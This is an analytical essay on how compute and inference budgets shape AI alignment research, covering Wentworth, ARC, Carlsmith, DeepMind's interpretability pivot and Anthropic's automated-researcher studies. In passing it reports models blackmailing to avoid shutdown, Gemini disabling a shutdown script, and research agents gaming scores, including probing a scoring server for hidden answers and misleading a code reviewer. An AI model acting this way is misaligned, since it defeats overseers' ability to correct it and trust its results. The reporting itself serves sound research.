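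In his main example, two newcomers each have a few months of funding. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. His progress is easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether he has made humanity safer. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left are working on problems like Bob's.

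Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly sees the hard part of Alice's problem, has no idea where to start and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterward, perhaps by arguing that the easier problem will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder one. He also thinks that a lab chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI, and must choose between two safety thinkers, will endorse the one whose views are easier to reconcile with racing.

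Wentworth acknowledges that the story of Alice and Bob would work the same way if Bob's problem were the right one. The selection argument therefore can't establish that the field has its priorities wrong. A hostile reviewer argues below the post that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should consider whether they can make progress. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people in the MATS training program. A more favorable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful, but thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity without aiming at the central problem.

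Bob doesn't need many GPUs, either. Tangible results keep him funded, and he could get them from small models or a few proofs. Compute probably strengthens the effect by making tangible results easier to produce, but if Wentworth is right, a lab that removed every reward for using GPUs would still lose Alice and keep Bob. Accordingly, Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and give them a community of their own, and he doesn't mention computing budgets.

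Conceptual work may also have lost standing for reasons unrelated to compute. One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* points out that MIRI developed and promoted agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. When MIRI all but declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. A young researcher who then avoided the subject was responding to its reputation, and would have done so even at a lab with no GPUs to offer.

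### What conceptual work has produced

Critics of conceptual work usually reply that its methods don't work or don't exist yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked with the Superalignment team, made this case in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He was especially skeptical of attempts to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs.

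Leike's account of 2025 supports the case for compute-heavy work. Early in the year, several companies' models lied, cheated on coding tests and, in test scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at behavior like the blackmail, and from Sonnet 4.5 onward its rate in the company's tests was essentially zero. Conceptual researchers can't point to a comparable improvement in a widely used model. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

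Judging conceptual work by finished methods also overlooks the experimental methods that began as conceptual proposals. Anthropic's 2023 statement gives debate as an example of a method that needs large models. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced debate in 2018 as a largely conceptual proposal, when no model could argue well enough for a serious test. In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Researchers later ran experiments on both ideas. In the 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, Irving and his coauthors warn that debate may fail because it lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that could be wrong together.

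If a conceptual idea takes five years to become testable, the people who run the experiments will get much of the credit, and a manager who reviews budgets every quarter will go through 20 reviews without seeing a result. But managers can't wait that long for every theorist, because most untested ideas never lead to anything.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment mathematically, is making one of the clearest current attempts to turn theory into a method. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet that takes on the core difficulties directly. The aim, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

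The obvious way to estimate the rate of an event is to run the model many times and count. If the event is rare and has probability p, a researcher needs about 3/p runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At one cent per run, an event that happens once in a million runs would take 3 million runs and cost $30,000. An event that happens once in a billion runs would take 3 billion runs and cost $30 million. ARC hopes to calculate the rate from the model's internal structure instead. Its "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that wherever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the structure can do at least as well. If the conjecture holds for real models, theory could replace a lot of compute.

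ARC is still far from that. Jacob Hilton, its vice president of research, says in *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling in early work, and that the team then moved to theory on much simpler networks with random weights. An ARC researcher reported that progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. That progress was theoretical, however, and a critic of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* asked for less ambition and more effort to check the assumptions against real models. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda in years. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the agenda full time, so results may be slow partly because few people have worked on it.

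### Carlsmith on what people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, regardless of how much compute it uses. People judge "number-go-up" research by whether a score improved. They judge "normal science" by whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and experts usually come to agree. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because mathematicians can check proofs. People can judge what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it.

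Carlsmith's category is narrower than conceptual safety work as a whole. A theorem from ARC needs almost no GPUs, but other mathematicians can check it, so he would treat it as normal science. Whether the theorem matters for a dangerous model is a conceptual question in his sense. He also counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

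Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a poor one with conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries. He is therefore more optimistic about automating experimental alignment work. Once that work is automated, labs could run a great deal of it to find better ways of supervising AI systems on conceptual questions. One way to test a supervision method would be to hide recent results in string theory from an AI system and see whether physicists who don't know the subject can use the system to reproduce them. If the method passes tests like this, a lab has more reason to trust it on questions where nobody knows the answer.

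This argument is about which work comes first. Carlsmith expects building a safe superintelligence to take substantial conceptual research, and he repeats in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that alignment may require a lot of it. He is cautiously optimistic that a trustworthy automated researcher can be built first, without major conceptual advances, but he declines to say how a field should divide its effort.

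Carlsmith also answers the claim that experiments can never be enough. Researchers can't safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could, but people often predict untested behavior from evidence. Carlsmith is confident that an acquaintance wouldn't stab him with a butcher knife, although he has never handed the man one. The comparison is fair but limited, because Carlsmith has a lifetime of experience with people, who don't usually change much when handed a knife, whereas Soares's sharp left turn is a claim that AI systems will change.

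Another objection is that normal science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allows. A reader who replied to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. The reader thought one measurement depended on an unstated, mistaken assumption. More measurements of the same kind would have repeated the mistake, so somebody had to notice the assumption, and that work produces no data of its own.

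In practice, each step of Carlsmith's plan is easier to fund than the next. A lab can see the benefits of automated experiments immediately, while their use in supervising conceptual research comes later and is harder to demonstrate. A lab could therefore stop halfway, even if Carlsmith has the order right.

### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic goals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to fully understand how neural networks work, but it changed direction in 2025 because it thought its research was too rarely checked against results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now picks a goal that matters for safety and measures progress toward it with a "proxy task" on current models.

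The team learned this lesson from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that researchers hope to interpret. It spent much of 2024 on them and made them reproduce the activity more accurately, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. Many of the results on concrete tasks were disappointing. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It concluded that the technique was useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model but did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

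The team now recommends trying the method that needs the fewest resources first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Examining the internals of a model that size takes a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model appeared confused about whether to finish its math problems or let itself be shut down. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it complied every time, which answered their question, so they stopped there.

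Here a demand for measurable results reduced the use of compute. Training autoencoders for large models takes a lot of GPU time, while prompting takes almost none. Given the multitask problem, one would expect researchers under pressure to show results to run more and larger experiments. This team did the opposite, apparently because it measures whether a task is solved and gives no credit for the size of the method.

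DeepMind's view of selection is also nearly the opposite of Wentworth's. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to be more common than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. Both could be right, since funders may favor tangible results while researchers drift toward elegant methods. A large autoencoder project can satisfy both groups without making anyone safer. Neither side offers a count of projects, so both claims are informed impressions from people who would like others to work more as they do.

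The change drew objections from people who value understanding for its own sake. One commenter on the post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that the safety field seems to have given up on solving the whole problem. Another replies that most progress is incremental. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a metric, the research that survives will be whatever did so, even if it explained nothing. DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity and that a proxy can mislead, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie.

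### Sorting recent projects by compute need

Many recent projects fall between large experiments and pure arguments. The table sorts seven from 2025 and 2026. Only the automated research study has a published cost, so the other ratings are estimates based on what each project involved.

| Project | What the researchers ran | What was hard to get | Compute need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's work on blackmail and similar behavior | Training of its own frontier models | A place in a frontier training program | High |
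| Anthropic's study of AI organizations | Teams of AI agents working toward common goals | Many model calls | Moderate |
| Anthropic's automated alignment researchers | Nine agents that trained small open models | About $18,000 for tokens and training | Low |
| Anthropic's repeat of its tests on Sonnet 4.5 | A finished model with one internal pattern removed | Access to the model's internals | Low |
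| DeepMind's shutdown study | Prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro | A good guess about the cause | Very low |
| ARC's matching sampling work | Mathematics and simple random networks | Mathematicians | Very low |
| Bowkis and colleagues on automated alignment | No experiments | Time to think | None |

Only the project at the top clearly requires an allocation that researchers compete for inside a lab. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, which followed up on the blackmail findings. Even here, much of the cost may be shared, because Anthropic trains frontier models anyway and can add safety data to the process. The study of AI organizations, which Anthropic summarizes on its research blog, found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Such a project uses inference instead of training, and its cost should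 fall quickly as inference gets cheaper.

The middle rows are cheap experiments, a third category beside compute-heavy and conceptual work. They let researchers work with real models, as Anthropic's 2023 statement recommends, without using much GPU time. The $18,000 study would use about five weeks of an Anthropic fellow's compute allowance. Carlsmith's list of experimental alignment work includes another likely example, a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in unrelated ways. The study fine-tuned existing models, which took far less compute than training them from scratch.

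Some experiments that need little compute still depend on a lab's permission. Anyone can send prompts to a public model, but only a company's staff, or outsiders it trusts, can alter the internals of an unreleased one. A safety researcher doing this work would gain more from access to the newest model than from another thousand GPUs.

Low-compute experiments could also help separate Wentworth's explanation from the effect of compute as a reward. They produce tangible results but do little for a researcher who wants to be seen using a lot of GPUs. If the field rewards tangible results, low-compute experiments should multiply while conceptual work declines. If heavy compute use is the reward, they should decline too, as researchers enlarge studies that a few prompts could have settled.

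## Experiments on what inference buys in safety research

AI agents can now run many low-compute experiments by themselves, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how much safety research agents can do with a given amount of inference. The agents did best on problems where solutions could be scored automatically. A large inference budget could therefore draw safety researchers toward such problems even if none of them cared about status or feared losing an allocation.

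### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

In a study of automated alignment researchers published in April 2026, Anthropic gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels the training data for a larger one. The aim is to find a training method that lets the larger model do well even though some labels are wrong. In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

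Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The student is the larger model, and the ceiling is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A method that brings the student to 75 percent recovers 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

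Computing the ceiling requires correct labels, which people would not have when supervising a system more capable than themselves. Researchers can therefore compute the score only in experiments where they already know the answers.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the study's researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem by proposing ideas, writing code, training models and sharing their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. With the accuracies in the example above, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6 percent accuracy and 0.97 to 79.4 percent.

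The agents cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year and works 250 days, two researchers cost about $16,800 for seven days. On those assumptions, Anthropic paid roughly as much for the human attempt as for the agents' much better result.

But the comparison favors the agents in two ways. They could try any method, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The $18,000 also leaves out the work of the people who chose the problem, built the datasets and removed patterns the agents could have exploited. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

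Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the examples whose labels fitted how the student already grouped similar items internally, and reached 0.75. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for many failed attempts.

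The agents also benefited greatly from a few sentences of human direction. Each received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. When Anthropic left these out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was less than 0.7, a little under three times the human baseline. But prescribing a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse.

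### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that scored best by luck, and used it to train the next generation.

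The most elaborate trick extracted hidden answers from the server that calculated the scores. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. A cap on submissions stopped them only when it allowed no more than about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

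Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But repeated scoring on the same test can also inflate the results of a legitimate method, because some versions will do well by luck. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, and results on new data are a better guide.

When the researchers applied the agents' best method to other datasets, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

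The method that scored 0.78 in the main experiment had no clear success when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, adding only half a point. It relied on the larger model's own preferences between replies, and in Anthropic's production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences might have worked.

### Ten known alignment failures

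A follow-up study made the agents' task more useful and their score harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Every proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU.

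The score was again the share of a gap that a method closed, this time the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. To discourage agents from improving one test at the expense of others, Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and then takes a root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on the third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 40 percent on all three gets 40 percent by either measure.

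The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods the agents developed on only one test did not carry over in this way. The inference was therefore of little use unless someone first chose a varied set of tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

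The cost figures still show why a safety team would want a large inference budget. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would use about $960 of inference, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. These figures exclude GPU time for training.

Human direction helped less than in Anthropic's first study. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. All the agents had read a survey of earlier research, which may have given them enough ideas to start from.

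Gaming was less common but did not disappear. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its code.

The study also came closer to production than Anthropic's attempt with Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the result does not show that the two models were almost equally safe in general.

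Both studies came partly from the Anthropic Fellows program. Anthropic sells the models that did the research, so it has an interest in showing that they can do it well. It has published the code for both studies, which makes the results easier to check.

### Proofs that consume inference

Theorists doing conceptual safety work have long needed little besides their own time, so they used little computing power. AI mathematics is changing that. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.

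According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) very roughly convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. They report that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. It also produced a complete, computer-checkable proof for 42 percent.

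OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and more than nine in ten attempts produced nothing that OpenAI released. If failures cost as much as successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per problem with a result. A few problems cost much more. The 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues say that some earlier OpenAI results had used swarms of 10,000 agents.

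At these prices, inference can cost a theory project more than labor does. The earlier cost estimates assumed three people working for six months, at a labor cost of $450,000, and almost no computing for conceptual work. Suppose the same three people give agents 1,000 precise questions in that time, fewer than three per person per working day. At $100 to $1,000 per question, the inference costs between $100,000 and $1 million, or from about a fifth of the labor cost to more than twice as much. The chips for the compute-heavy project cost about the same, between $115,000 and $1.15 million.

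Some alignment theory is well suited to this kind of work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), an earlier release, included results in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. The UK's Alignment Project invites proposals in complexity theory, among other subjects. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is a mathematical conjecture, so agents could try to prove precise versions of it or find counterexamples. People would still have to judge whether the proven results matter for a dangerous model.

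Conceptual work is therefore no longer reliably cheap. A theorist whose questions can be stated as theorems may want as large an inference budget as an experimenter, and could compete for status by using it, but would still have little reason to compete for GPUs to train models. For threat analysis or the choice of definitions, agents can read and criticize drafts, but no proof checker can confirm that an answer is right, so it is harder to tell whether a thousand attempts are better than ten.

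### Problems without an automatic score

The gap between these kinds of work also appears in tests of AI research ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In its original results, this time doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

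Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The failure to design evaluations matters especially for safety research. Anthropic expected evaluation to become the bottleneck once agents could generate and test ideas cheaply, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed people to choose good tests. If agents can't yet design useful evaluations, a bigger inference budget does little to remove that bottleneck. Grading philosophical arguments is the closest of METR's tasks to conceptual safety work, although models can help a researcher find objections without being good at grading.

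Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point to a project in which expert reviewers rejected agent-written papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two such cases. Researchers who had written papers on the same questions scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticized poorly motivated experiments, a lack of new contributions and dense writing. One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no signal from inside a model could work after trying a few that failed.

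Two papers are a small sample, but a larger test had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), ten scientists supplied 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents took more than 1,900 hours to produce 135 submissions, none of which met all three of the benchmark's conditions. The agents failed even though the scientists had already chosen what to study.

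The gap may come partly from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can do this. If companies find a good way to reward judgment during training, the gap could narrow quickly. Agents could also become far better at both kinds of work but still do better on tasks that can be scored.

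### How a budget favors work that agents can score

A researcher with a large inference budget therefore has a good reason to choose a problem with a score. The earlier model of a researcher with 10 units of effort shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the researcher values scored and unscored work equally and would divide the effort 5 and 5 without agents. If agents make scored work three times as productive and unscored work 1.2 times as productive, the researcher maximizes 3√x + 1.2√y, where x is the effort spent on scored work and y the effort spent on unscored work. The researcher would then spend about 8.6 units on scored work and 1.4 on unscored work.

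This shift is larger than the one caused by a reward for compute use in the earlier example, but here nobody is seeking a bigger budget or a higher rank. It is also the right choice if the researcher has valued both kinds of work correctly. If unscored work is worth twice as much as the researcher thinks, the best division is 6.1 and 3.9. The agents have still made it sensible to do more scored work than before, but the researcher does too much of it because they undervalue unscored work, and no rule about token budgets would correct that mistake.

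Wen and colleagues expect agents to have the opposite effect, freeing people for "vaguer, riskier bets" that need human judgment. They argue that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on those bets. If agents needed no human time for scored work, the researcher in the example could spend all 10 units on unscored work.

Whether agents free researchers for other work depends on how much attention the agents need. Someone has to build the tests, look for new ways of gaming them and decide whether the results mean anything, and this work could fill the hours that the agents save. A lab could find out by tracking how researchers spend their time and which projects use the most tokens. If tokens go to scored projects while researchers' hours move to unscored ones, agents are freeing researchers as Wen and colleagues hope, but if both move to scored projects,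 the budget is narrowing the research.

How a lab divides its inference between safety and other research also matters. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research on AI capabilities usually has tight feedback, because a team can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect tests. The same inference budget may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues also list allocating resources among research directions as among the hardest tasks to check, which is a reason not to leave it to agents.

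### Whether agents reduce the need for GPUs

Agents still need experiment compute to test their ideas. A bigger inference budget reduces the need for GPUs if agents can replace large experiments with clever small ones, but it makes GPUs scarcer if every new idea needs its own large experiment.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute and research labor can replace each other. It is roughly the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work. At zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a delivery company needs one driver for each truck on the road.

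Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for how the two combine into research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and research effort all start at 1. The table shows what happens if agents multiply labor while compute stays the same.

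| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never reach 2 without more compute, however many agents the lab runs.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated compute as a simple quantity, they got 2.58. When they measured it by the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its best models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies fixed proportions.

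The two versions give different results because models grew so quickly. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and the largest models need 100 times as much of it. A lab responds by using 50 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, this is a strong response to a lower price and implies an elasticity of about 1.7. But an experiment at the frontier now costs 10 times as much, and the lab can run only half as many per researcher. Measured in frontier experiments, this is a weak response to a higher price and implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

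Raw compute is the better measure if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but the number of large experiments matters more if a finding is reliable only near the frontier.

The data can't settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and their data end before agents did much research.

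Newer evidence suggests that compute has not yet severely limited AI research in general. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's progress was roughly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, and that there was no observed bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the company could also add compute as its agents improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treats a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible limit, but leaves it out of its model of when AI can replace human researchers.

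For safety research, σ probably varies from project to project. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only half an hour of training per method, so one agent with its own GPU could test at most 96 methods in 48 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for a day, the same agent could test only two in that time. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow down for this reason as it turns to harder failures. A team studying such failures would benefit more from extra GPUs than from extra tokens. A theorist whose agents write proofs would not have this problem, because checking a proof takes little computing power and no model training.
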